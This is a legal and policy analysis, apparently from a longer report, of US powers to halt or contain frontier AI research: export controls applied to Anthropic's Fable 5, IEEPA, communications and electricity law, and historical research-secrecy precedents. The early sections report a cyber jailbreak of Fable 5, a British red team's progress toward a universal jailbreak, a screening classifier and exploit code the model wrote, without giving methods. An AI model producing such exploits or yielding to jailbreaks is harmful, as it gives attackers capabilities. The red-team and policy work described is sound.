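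Anthropic had also worked with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic said it would also give officials earlier access to its most capable new models, assign technical staff to work with their evaluators, and set aside computing power for government testing. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, so not all of it resulted from the letter.

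### The disagreement over the threat

Sacks gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons. He said the jailbreak meant the model could operate as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". In his account, the letter was a last resort after Anthropic refused to act voluntarily.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the order, described the jailbreak as narrow. The company said it had seen only minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company favoured giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set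 out in statute.

Anthropic later acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. It reported that all eight other models it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, a control on Fable 5 alone would have done little to keep this capability from attackers. But Anthropic ran those tests itself, and it wanted to put Fable 5 back on sale.

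Other testers had found more than Amazon had. Xander Davies, who leads the red team at Britain's AI Security Institute, wrote on 9 June that his team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Within hours the team got malicious answers to single questions, and after two more days it could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious steps in a row. Anthropic maintained that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, which is compatible with Davies's account. It is unclear whether the British results influenced Commerce.

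The government had another concern that fitted its legal grounds better. Semafor reported that officials worried about Anthropic giving Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That concern could support a finding that the model might reach a foreign intelligence service, but it would not explain why Anthropic's British or Canadian employees needed a licence.

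Much of the outside criticism concerned the order's breadth and secrecy. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift it. A European Commission spokesperson said such measures should not discriminate against partners, and the British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. Just Security argued that private directives to single companies prevent the industry and the public from knowing what threat the government is addressing. Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) noted that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber capabilities.

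### OpenAI's restricted release

The administration also limited the release of an OpenAI model that month, without any known export control order. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's partial authorisation, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and said it would start with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. OpenAI had already shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities, and it told them which partners were taking part. The government individually approved the roughly 20 organisations that received access, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). OpenAI said such restricted access should not become the default, and that it planned a general release in the following weeks.

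An executive order of 2 June had already created a voluntary process for this kind of cooperation. But OpenAI received the request while its main competitor's best models were offline, so it had good reason to think Commerce might send it a letter if it refused. The request worked much as the Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act had worked on other AI companies in February.

The request to OpenAI and most of the order against Anthropic restricted customers. Neither is known to have stopped American employees from using the restricted models to develop new ones, which is the activity a warning would be about.

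### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The June order applied to people who used a model running on Anthropic's servers. They sent prompts and received answers but never obtained the model weights. It is doubtful whether the export control regulations cover this kind of use.

Export controls fit the weights themselves much better, and Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest example of controlled technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended export controls to some model weights. The Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule and announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it. Lutnick's letter named the Fable and Mythos models themselves, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a first for Commerce. The firm adds that the regulations define technology by its connection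 to another item, and that Lutnick did not identify one.

The government's position on access contradicted its earlier guidance. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said using cloud software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies relied on those opinions, and BIS still had them on its website in June. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that theoretical or potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests its supporters thought existing law did not cover remote access.

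Commerce could respond that access to a model can eventually let users copy its capabilities through distillation, which means training a competing model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation with reverse engineering, in which programmers laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code even though it can be reverse engineered, so the possibility of distillation seems a poor reason to treat every prompt as an export.

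Rozenshtein has also suggested that some of a model's answers could count as controlled technology. An answer might qualify if it contained the information needed to build a regulated cyberattack tool. This could justify a control on those answers, but to justify banning every foreign user, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block such answers.

The letter's worldwide reach also fit poorly with the provisions Lutnick cited. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but he applied it to foreign nationals from every country. The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires for identifying emerging technologies and, if not, what allowed it to skip those steps. A narrower letter about transfers of weights to people or companies with links to the countries the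 rule covers would have had a much firmer legal basis. The later section on American courts considers how far judges could review such a letter.

### The letter in the invented case

Suppose Commerce sent the invented developer, 600 of whose 2,000 research staff are foreign nationals, a letter like the one it sent Anthropic. Commerce's legal position would be stronger in one respect than it was in June, because researchers at a frontier developer may handle the model's weights and read its training code. Letting a foreign employee see source code is a clear example of a deemed export. Commerce would have a weaker case for controlling a foreign researcher who only gives instructions to the research agents, for the same reasons as with Anthropic's customers.

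Commerce would have more trouble showing a military-intelligence risk. The developer has no customers for this model, so officials would have to rely on the danger of theft, a disloyal employee or a copy in the Gulf data centre. A warning that AI agents run most of the experiments would not show any of these.

If the letter remained in force, the number of people it excluded would depend on their immigration status. If 200 of the 600 foreign nationals had green cards, the developer would have to remove the other 400, a fifth of its research staff, from the work. Losing them could cripple teams that depended on a few specialists. Rozenshtein warned in June that barring foreign employees might also exclude some of the researchers best able to fix the problem.

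The remaining 1,600 could continue working. Even if all 600 had to leave, 1,400 American staff would still have the model, the agents and 200,000 accelerators. The agents have no nationality, so the letter would not limit what they did under American supervision. A rule about foreigners' access would therefore work worst against the most automated laboratory, because it would depend least on its foreign staff.

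The accidental shutdown in June would probably not happen again either. Anthropic switched off its models because it could not tell which customers were foreign. An employer can check the nationality and immigration status of its own staff, so it could close only the affected accounts.

Commerce might try to reach American staff through a different export rule, section 744.6, which requires American people and companies to obtain a licence before supporting certain foreign military-intelligence operations, or the development of missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The rule defines support very broadly, and BIS can apply it through is-informed letters, but someone must be pursuing one of the listed activities. Those activities do not include training a more capable general-purpose model in an American data centre for the developer's own use.

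A licence requirement would be more useful for containing the weights. If there was no copy in the Gulf, the developer could not lawfully send one there without Commerce's permission. If a copy was already there, the requirement could cover moving it to another country or transferring it to someone else in the same country. It could also prevent the developer from sending improved versions as its agents produced them, leaving the 50,000 accelerators there with an ageing model. The requirement would not stop research on the copy already there or apply to moving weights between data centres inside the United States.

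Officials could also use the licence requirement to bargain, as they did with Anthropic. Commerce could let the foreign employees return if the developer admitted inspectors and capped the share of experiments run by agents. The developer might accept if it needed those employees urgently or wanted to update its model in the Gulf. Otherwise, it could refuse and continue the research in the United States with American staff.

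Commerce could send the same letter to every American frontier developer, or publish a general control. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list, to set technical thresholds that apply to all developers. This would answer the complaint that the government had singled out one company, and would make it harder for weights to leave any developer. But a 0Y521 listing would still be an export control, so each developer could continue automating its research inside the United States.

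## National emergency powers over transactions, networks and electricity

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is potentially much stronger than an export control. Once the president has declared a national emergency, the act lets him or her prohibit the use of property as well as its transfer. Prohibiting the use of a data centre would halt its work. But this power covers only property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and most of what the hypothetical developer uses for research is American. Laws on communications and electricity do not require a foreign link, but legislators wrote them for other dangers.

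### What IEEPA allows

The U.S. *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (IEEPA, 1977) applies to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The president must declare an emergency about that threat and can use the powers only to address it. Presidents have found these conditions easy to meet. According to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, IEEPA was the sole or main statute behind 65 of the 71 emergencies declared under the National Emergencies Act by the time the memorandum appeared.

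Once an emergency is in force, the president can "direct and compel", void or prohibit almost any dealing in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The president can also block such property while officials are investigating, a power Congress added in 2001. This could be valuable in the first days after a warning, when the government would have suspicions but little evidence. Officials can require anyone to hand over sworn reports, contracts and letters about the transactions and property the Act covers.

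Blocking property under IEEPA does not transfer ownership to the government. The act lets the president confiscate property only when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked by a foreign country or foreign nationals, and only from foreigners he finds took part in or aided the hostilities or attack. He therefore cannot use it to confiscate an American developer's model weights.

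Breaking an IEEPA order is a more serious offence than breaking one under the Defense Production Act. A wilful violation of IEEPA carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The president must consult Congress "in every possible instance" before using IEEPA powers and send it a report as soon as he uses them, but he does not need its approval.

The invented case is hard to fit under IEEPA even before the question of a foreign interest arises, because the warning concerns what an American company is doing in the United States. The president could declare an emergency over a related foreign danger, such as a hostile intelligence service stealing the model's weights. That would support an order restricting who can receive copies. It would be a weaker basis for stopping experiments, because the experiments are not the declared threat. The president could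 argue that each experiment makes the model more worth stealing, but by that reasoning almost any valuable American technology could come under IEEPA.

### Looking for a foreign interest

The statute refers to property in which a foreign country or national has "any interest". The developer has several foreign connections that might qualify.

If a Gulf investment fund owned 5 percent of the company, the president could freeze the fund's shares and any dividends, because the fund has an interest in them. But the data centres belong to the company, and under the rule the Treasury Department applies to most sanctions, a company counts as blocked when blocked persons together own at least half of it. The government could argue that "any interest" covers a shareholder's indirect stake in the company's machines, but that reading would let the president shut down most large American corporations.

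Foreign customers are even less useful to officials, because the developer has never released the model. Officials could block foreign payments for the developer's other products, which would reduce the money available for research but would not prohibit any experiment.

The 600 foreign researchers have interests in their salaries, employment contracts and perhaps stock options. Unlike the deemed-export rule, IEEPA makes no exception for green card holders, so an order under it could in principle affect all 600. The American staff and the research agents could continue working under such an order, as they could under the export control letter.

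Foreign factories probably made the accelerators, but a manufacturer ordinarily has no interest in a chip after selling it. A foreign bank that lent money against the chips would have an interest in them as security, so under the statute's wording the president might be able to prohibit their use. This is probably the government's best argument for a halt inside the United States. But the developer could weaken it by repaying the loan or finding an American lender, and a court might ask why an order about a dangerous model depended on who had financed the hardware. IEEPA could more easily stop further chip imports, which would limit the developer's growth without affecting the 200,000 accelerators it already has.

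The 50,000 accelerators in the Gulf have much clearer foreign links, including local suppliers and perhaps a local landlord or partner. The president could prohibit the American parent from paying for the site, servicing it or sending it new model versions. IEEPA would therefore be most useful against the Gulf site, which does the smaller part of the developer's research.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI largely kept this foreign focus, using IEEPA to direct Commerce to require American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers. Its legal basis for doing so was an emergency that President Obama had declared in 2015 over foreign hacking. The rule Commerce proposed in January 2024 would also have required providers to report foreign transactions that could lead to the training of a powerful model usable for malicious cyber activity. *Existing Authorities for Oversight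 of Frontier AI Models* notes that the order's IEEPA provision caused much less controversy than the reporting duty under the Defense Production Act. It also suggests that IEEPA could support a partial licensing system, in which American laboratories would have to pass safety evaluations before selling AI services abroad. That system would not cover the invented developer, which is not selling its model to anyone.

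### The TikTok and WeChat cases

IEEPA may not apply even where there is a clear foreign interest, because it excludes some subjects. The president cannot use it to regulate, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials. The statute's examples include films, photographs, publications and CD-ROMs. A separate exemption protects personal communications that involve no transfer of anything of value. Congress added the informational materials exemption in 1988, after the government seized magazines and books from embargoed countries, and widened it in 1994 to cover newer media.

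These exemptions became important in August 2020, when President Trump used IEEPA against two Chinese-owned apps, the video service TikTok and the messaging service WeChat. He said China could use them to obtain Americans' personal data and spread propaganda. Commerce then published lists of business transactions it would prohibit, such as American app stores distributing TikTok and American companies hosting it. The government argued that it was regulating deals between businesses, leaving users free to communicate.

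TikTok sued in Washington, and on 27 September Nichols (2020), in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump*, blocked the app store ban hours before it was due to start. He found that the prohibitions were meant to eventually reduce the number of American users to zero, and so at least indirectly regulated the videos, photographs and news that those users exchanged with people abroad. On 30 October Judge Wendy Beetlestone blocked all the TikTok prohibitions in a separate case brought by users in Pennsylvania, and in December Nichols blocked the ones he had not already blocked.

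*An “IEEPA-Free Zone” for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?* (Jeydel and Egan, 2021) explains that the two judges read "indirectly" differently. Beetlestone considered the effect of the prohibitions, which would have stopped Americans from using the app to exchange material. Nichols, in his December opinion in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump*, considered what the government was trying to control. He reasoned that closing the New York Times because it smuggled drugs along with its copies might not regulate news, but closing it to keep out Russian propaganda would, even if the government did so by banning the sale of paper to it.

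The government appealed, arguing that its real concern was data such as users' locations and browsing histories, and that users could post the same videos elsewhere. President Biden revoked the TikTok and WeChat orders in June 2021, before any appeals court had decided how far the exemption extended.

The WeChat order failed for a different reason. In *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked it on First Amendment free-speech grounds, without deciding whether the government had exceeded its powers under IEEPA. The court found that many Chinese speakers in the United States had no practical substitute for WeChat. It also found "scant little evidence" that banning the app for everyone would address the security risk, when the government could have taken narrower steps such as removing it from official devices. Commerce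 published its list of prohibitions on 18 September 2020, and the court's order blocking them is dated the next day. A developer that had prepared its court filings in advance might therefore stop an IEEPA order almost as quickly as the government could issue it.

Courts have continued to enforce these limits. In *Order granting PI* (2025), a federal court in Maine called the president's IEEPA authority "broad but not unlimited" in a case about sanctions on the International Criminal Court. A later ruling on the same sanctions, described in ACLU's *Plaintiffs Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026), held that an order restricting speech only when it benefits a sanctioned person regulates speech by its content. Researchers could make a similar argument if the government sanctioned a developer's foreign partner and forbade them to advise that partner.

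The exemption's effect on AI depends largely on whether model weights count as information. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* considers this unsettled. A developer could point out that the exemption applies "regardless of format or medium of transmission". The government could reply that weights are more like machinery than a film or a news report, because people use them to run software and cannot read them. The exemption also excludes material controlled under certain export control provisions, so weights already subject to those controls might not be protected.

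Under a Treasury regulation, the exemption does not cover informational materials "not fully created and in existence" at the time of a transaction, or services that help to create them. The model that the research agents are building does not exist yet, so the government could also argue that the regulation allows restrictions on building it. But Nichols thought the regulation went too far, because a rule about services can also control information indirectly.

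The exemption would matter more for containing the weights than for halting research. An order against sending the weights to the Gulf would target a cross-border transfer of what may be information. An order against running experiments in an American data centre would target the activity itself, and any effect on imported or exported information would be incidental, as it would be if the government closed the newspaper for smuggling drugs. The foreign-interest requirement creates the opposite problem, because officials can satisfy it most easily for the Gulf site and least easily for the American ones. The Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, which the later section on American courts discusses, has since given challengers another reason to argue for a narrow reading of IEEPA.

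### Foreign technology in American networks

The orders against TikTok and WeChat relied on a national emergency that President Trump had declared in May 2019 in Executive Order 13873. That order lets the Commerce Department prohibit Americans from acquiring or using information and communications technology from companies that a "foreign adversary" owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. It can do so only if the technology poses an undue risk of sabotage to American communications systems or an unacceptable risk to national security. The department's list of adversaries includes China, Russia and Iran. The WeChat plaintiffs did not challenge Executive Order 13873 itself, and it remained in force after they won. In 2024, the department used its rules under the order to ban American sales of antivirus software made by the Russian company Kaspersky.

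These rules depend on where technology comes from. If the hypothetical developer connected its accelerators with Chinese networking equipment, Commerce might be able to prohibit the equipment's use, and the machines could not work together until the developer installed replacements. Commerce could also act if the agents relied partly on a Chinese model. But the developer's own model is American, and the rules would not apply to an American company running it on chips from Taiwan or South Korea, because no supplier would be from an adversary country. Even a successful prohibition would only interrupt the research, since the developer could lawfully resume the same experiments once it had replaced the Chinese parts.

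### Section 606 of the Communications Act

Section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close communications facilities or put them under government control, with separate rules for radio and for wires. It doesn't require any foreign interest.

The president can use the radio power, section 606(c), after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public peril or disaster, or another national emergency, if he considers its use necessary for national security or defense. He can then close radio stations, remove their equipment or let a government department use them, with compensation for the owners. President Roosevelt relied on section 606 in December 1941 to bring radio stations under government control.

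The dispute over data centres comes from another phrase in section 606(c). The president can also close any "device" that emits electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Computers emit radiation in that range as a by-product. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* suggests that the definition could arguably cover most of the computers and data centres used for AI, at least if they run systems that can help with navigation. It adds that using the power this way would be unprecedented and that courts might reject it.

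The phrase's history makes the argument look weak. Congress added it in 1951, when planners feared that enemy bombers could find American cities by following radio signals. A server's faint emissions would not help a pilot five miles away. An AI system might well help someone plan a route, but the legal test is whether the device is suitable as a navigational aid. A general-purpose model that can answer questions about maps seems far from what Congress had in mind.

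The wire power, section 606(d), fits modern networks better but is harder to trigger. The president must proclaim a state or threat of war involving the United States. A disaster or other national emergency is not enough, so a warning about AI research automation would not be enough either unless it came with a threat of war. The president could then close "any facility or station for wire communication", which would certainly include fibre-optic lines. The Act's definition of wire communication also covers equipment and services incidental to transmission, so the government could claim that a whole data centre is such a facility. The developer would answer that its accelerators perform calculations and that other people's messages do not depend on them.

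Closing only the lines would separate the developer's sites from one another, keep the agents from acting on outside systems and make it harder to send weights abroad. But the accelerators inside each building could still work together over its internal network. Some experiments need nothing else, so agents already running could keep working until staff switched them off.

### Cutting the power

Emergency powers over electricity exist mainly to maintain supply, although cutting off power seems to be a simpler way to stop the accelerators. If each of the 200,000 American accelerators needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, together they draw 280 megawatts. Few customers use that much, and a utility can disconnect a site without knowing anything about AI.

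During a war, or after finding that an emergency exists, the energy secretary can use section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act to order companies to generate, deliver or transmit electricity and to make temporary connections. The emergency can result from a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity, equipment, fuel or water, or "other causes". In May 2025, for example, the Energy Department used this power to keep the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan running past its planned retirement.

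Without a power shortage, section 202(c) is very unlikely to support an order meant to stop research. The words "other causes" probably do not cover dangerous research, because courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it, and all of those concern energy supply. The available orders also concern supplying power, and the section does not mention cutting off a customer. In a shortage, the secretary might direct electricity to hospitals and leave less for a data centre.

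A grid security emergency order, under section 215A of the same Act, comes closer to a power to shut off electricity. The president must first identify in writing an actual or imminent cyberattack, electromagnetic pulse, geomagnetic storm or physical attack that threatens critical electricity infrastructure. The energy secretary can then order the owners, operators and users of that infrastructure to take emergency measures. An order lasts up to 15 days, and the secretary can extend it by up to 15 days at a time if the president confirms that the emergency continues.

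A large data centre might count as a user, so the secretary could perhaps order it to disconnect. But the order must be necessary to protect or restore the reliability of the grid. An order to shut down the developer's agents would meet that test if they had broken into a utility's control systems. A report that the agents were doing most of the company's research would not justify one, even if officials feared that the next model could attack the grid, unless they could show that an attack was imminent.

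Texas has gone further in preparing to disconnect data centres. Its 2025 law on large electricity users, Senate Bill 6, applies mainly to sites that need at least 75 megawatts. Sites that connect after 2025 must generally have equipment that allows their power to be cut during a firm load shed, when demand exceeds supply and utilities have to impose outages. If one of the developer's data centres was among these newer sites, the equipment to disconnect it would already be in place, but the legal trigger would still be a shortage of electricity. The grid operator can also tell some sites to switch to their backup generators in an emergency, which would relieve the grid but leave the accelerators running.

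In August 2026 Texas paused grid approvals for data centres. Such a pause delays sites waiting for a connection and could slow the hypothetical developer if its next model depended on a new data centre, but it would not disconnect the machines already doing the research. Regulators can manage new connections to protect the grid and other customers. If they used that authority to slow AI research when there was enough electricity, the developer could argue that they had exceeded their authority under utility law. A Texas governor who wanted to stop the research for reasons unrelated to the electricity supply would have a better argument under the state's disaster law, which is not limited to the grid.

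Officials might use a real electricity shortage as a pretext for disconnecting an AI developer, but they would have to explain why they had left similar data centres running. The order would also lose its justification when the shortage ended. Even during the shortage, a site with its own gas turbines could keep working as long as it had fuel. A sudden cut would also interrupt customers' services and safety experiments on the same machines, and could destroy records of the AI agents' activity that the government would need for its investigation.

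## How governments have controlled private research before

None of the laws in the earlier sections gives the president a clear power to stop research inside a private company. But the US government has controlled research before, including some it had not paid for. It has taken over equipment, owned a scarce material outright, forbidden people to disclose their discoveries and withheld grants. Some of these methods can stop research, while others only keep the results from spreading. A later section covers wartime factory seizures and the closure of gold mines in 1942, which raise questions of compensation.

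### Private radio in the First World War

The president's power over radio stations is older than section 606(c) of the Communications Act. Congress took much of that section's wording from the Radio Act of 1912, which was in force when the United States entered the First World War.

On 6 April 1917, the day Congress declared war, President Wilson ordered the Navy to take over the radio stations it needed and allowed the closure of the rest. The Navy took control of more than fifty commercial stations. Thousands of amateurs had to stop transmitting and take down their aerials. Many were experimenters who had built their equipment with their own money, so the closure stopped privately funded research as well as private messages. The Navy also influenced the research that continued. It promised to protect manufacturers from patent lawsuits over government equipment, which let them combine rival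 companies' inventions in one radio set.

Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels wanted to make the Navy's control of radio permanent, but Congress did not pass the bill. Amateurs could transmit again from late 1919, and the Navy returned the commercial stations in 1920.

The closure was fairly easy to police because anyone with a receiver could detect a working transmitter. Officials could find a large data centre too, but they could not tell from outside what its accelerators were doing. The declaration of war had also removed any doubt about whether the president could act.

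### Physicists who withheld their own papers

Physicists began restricting nuclear research before governments did. In early 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in New York, asked colleagues in several countries not to publish results that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. This first attempt failed because Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. Physicists managed to restrict publication only after war had begun in Europe. Szilard withheld a paper in February 1940, other physicists in the United States followed, and American journals began sending fission papers to a review committee.

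According to a history quoted in *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), the most important of the withheld papers was probably one on graphite. It showed that graphite absorbs few neutrons and would therefore make a good moderator, the material that slows neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. German scientists measured graphite wrongly, rejected it and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it.

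The physicists who withheld papers on fission did so voluntarily, so it didn't matter who had funded an experiment. But by the time they began, much of the basic science was already public. Their secrecy also drew attention to the work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from Western journals, and he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb programme.

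A similar agreement among AI researchers to withhold papers would do little after a warning. Frontier developers already keep much of their research from competitors, and not publishing a result does not slow the AI agents that produced it. Developers would have to agree to limit their experiments, as they could under section 708 of the Defense Production Act.

### Nuclear material and information that is secret from birth

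After the Second World War, Congress put both nuclear material and nuclear knowledge under government control. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissionable material in the country and nearly all the plants that could produce it. Private companies could not run their own reactors until the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let them build and operate reactors under licence. The government still owned the enriched uranium and plutonium until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964.

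Both Acts also restrict some information, which they call "restricted data". The 1954 Act's definition covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of these materials to produce energy. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone creates it, unless the government has declassified it. The rule applies even to a scientist who has never worked for the government or seen a classified document. In 2001, for example, the Energy Department classified parts of a laser method for enriching uranium that an Australian company, Silex Systems, had developed.

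Ordinary classification powers are narrower. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) quotes an executive order under President Carter that generally barred officials from classifying private research that did not draw on classified information, unless the government acquired a proprietary interest in it. The current order covers only information owned, controlled or produced by the government, or produced for it. The president therefore could not simply declare the hypothetical developer's training code secret.

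In 1979 the government invoked the born-secret rule to try to stop *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Wisconsin, from publishing an article in which the activist Howard Morland explained how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had compiled it from public sources, but the Energy Department claimed that it contained restricted data and sued. In March Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction against publication. He accepted that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its freedom of speech, but thought wrongly ruling against the government could open the way to nuclear annihilation.

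The injunction lasted about six months. In September, while the magazine's appeal was pending, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had worked out much of the same information. The government dropped the case because it could no longer protect the secret, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article. No appeals court decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. The case suggests that a judge may act quickly when officials describe a catastrophic danger, but it also shows that an order against one publisher achieves little once someone else makes the same discovery.

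The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 could apply to an AI model that contains nuclear secrets. If the invented developer's model could produce a workable weapon design, the Energy Department could argue that the model's answers, and perhaps its weights, contained restricted data. It could insist on strict limits on access. But a report that agents run most of the developer's experiments does not concern nuclear weapons, and *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* ranks the Act among the less promising powers for overseeing AI. Section 108 of the Act, an emergency power over nuclear material and facilities, is more useful as a template for new legislation, which a later section discusses.

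Congress could extend the Atomic Energy Act's category of restricted data to AI. Mark and Scher treat the Act as a precedent for letting agencies classify sensitive AI research even when it is done outside government. They warn that courts would see such classification as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication, so the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

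Such a rule could halt research as a side effect. People need a security clearance to see restricted data, and clearances often take months. Unless Congress made an exception, most of the developer's 2,000 researchers would have to stop work until they were cleared. Once enough of them were, the research could continue in secret, so Congress would need a separate rule if it wanted the halt to last.

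### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 reaches privately funded research more often than the Atomic Energy Act does, but only after someone applies for a patent. Suppose the invented developer sought a patent on a new training method. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, the procedure would be as follows:

1. Review. If the Commissioner of Patents thought publication might harm national security, he or she would show the application to the defence agencies, which include the Defense and Energy Departments.

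2. Order. If the head of one of those agencies concluded that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the commissioner would have to order secrecy and withhold the patent. The developer could appeal to the Commerce Secretary.

3. Renewal. The order would last up to a year, and the commissioner would renew it for another year whenever the agency determined that the national interest still required it. Orders in force during a war last until a year after hostilities end. Those in force during a national emergency declared by the president last until six months after the emergency.

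4. Penalty. Anyone who knew of the order and wilfully disclosed the invention could face a fine of up to $10,000, two years in prison, or both. The developer could also lose its patent application and any claim to compensation.

5. Compensation. Once the Patent Office found that the invention otherwise qualified for a patent, the developer could ask the agency to pay for damage caused by the order and for any government use of the invention. If they could not agree on a full settlement, the agency could pay up to 75 percent of what it considered fair, and the developer could sue for the rest.

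The safeguards on patent secrecy orders have often been weak in practice. President Truman's emergency declaration of 1950 kept orders in force without annual review until March 1979. The House Committee on Government Operations found in 1980 that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate. Inventors had filed only 29 compensation claims with the Defense Department since 1945, roughly one for every thousand orders that the military's patent board had requested. Orders could also outlast their purpose. The Air Force declassified a radar-absorbing tile in September 1970, but the secrecy order on its patent application remained until February 1975.

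According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force at the end of September 2024, compared with 6,149 at the end of 1958. The Patent Office had imposed 356 orders during the year and rescinded 40. An unofficial transcript titled *Your patent sucks* gives a figure of 6,543 orders for fiscal year 2025. Most orders concern inventions with some government connection. Private inventors received 25 in fiscal year 2023, none in 2024 and, according to the transcript, 18 in 2025.

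A patent examiner could refer an AI invention for review like any other, so secrecy orders could apply to AI today. But a developer can avoid this review by not applying for a patent, and it would normally keep its model weights and training code as trade secrets. US patent law also requires a human inventor, so a method that AI agents devised without enough human help might not qualify for a patent. Greater automation could therefore leave the government with fewer applications to review.

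Even when an order applied, it would forbid disclosing the invention but not using it, so the developer could continue using the method in its own data centres. An order might help stop a dangerous technique from reaching competitors, but it could not force the developer to halt its work.

### The cryptography orders of 1978

Civilian researchers objected to two secrecy orders issued under the Act, both on encryption devices. In October 1977 a foundation linked to the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee applied for a patent on a device by George Davida, a computer scientist there, and the secrecy order arrived six months later. According to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), the Patent Office gave no reason for the order and did not say how long it would last or whether Davida could appeal.

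The other order, in April 1978, covered a voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and other inventors in Seattle hoped to sell for use with marine and citizens' band radio. It applied even though the inventors, according to Reason's *Data Privacy*, had paid for the work themselves, whereas Davida had used a grant from the National Science Foundation, the government's main funder of basic science. A declassified document from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, describes how its director, Bobby Inman, chose to "err on the side of national security" in this case (Schneier 2021, *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s*).

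The inventors protested publicly, and newspapers took up both cases. The government lifted the order on Davida's device in June and the one on the scrambler in October. *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock* (1978) attributes the reversal in the Wisconsin case to contacts by the university's administration. The applicants had not used the formal procedure for challenging the order.

The NSA then tried persuasion. A study group of academics and an NSA lawyer considered compulsory review of cryptography papers but recommended a voluntary system, with Davida dissenting. Researchers could send papers to the agency when they submitted them to journals, and were free to reject its advice. By 1982 the agency had reviewed about 46 papers and raised security concerns about two, which it resolved with the authors. Wallerstein attributes this partly to the field's small size, with a few dozen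 researchers publishing fewer than 100 papers a year, and partly to the NSA's expertise. The NSA still worried that someone might publish a major breakthrough without showing it first.

AI research has far more people and papers, and most of the experiments relevant to a warning would never reach a journal. A voluntary review of experiments before they run would be more useful, but officials would need enough expertise to judge the experiments and enough staff to keep up with the AI agents running them.

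### Virus research and federal money

The US government has controlled risky virus research mainly by deciding what it will fund. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the Obama administration paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to transmit. It also asked researchers already doing such work to stop voluntarily, whether their funding was federal or private. The National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, later let some of the affected projects continue. It ended the pause in December 2017, and the government introduced case-by-case review of proposed experiments.

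President Trump's executive order of May 2025 told agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly work that makes a pathogen more harmful, until they had a stricter policy. It also ended federal support for this work in countries such as China and Iran. An institution that broke the rules could lose access to federal life-science grants for up to five years. The order asked officials to devise a strategy for research without federal funding and to propose legislation to fill any gaps in their powers. This suggests the White House did not think existing law gave it the same control over private laboratories.

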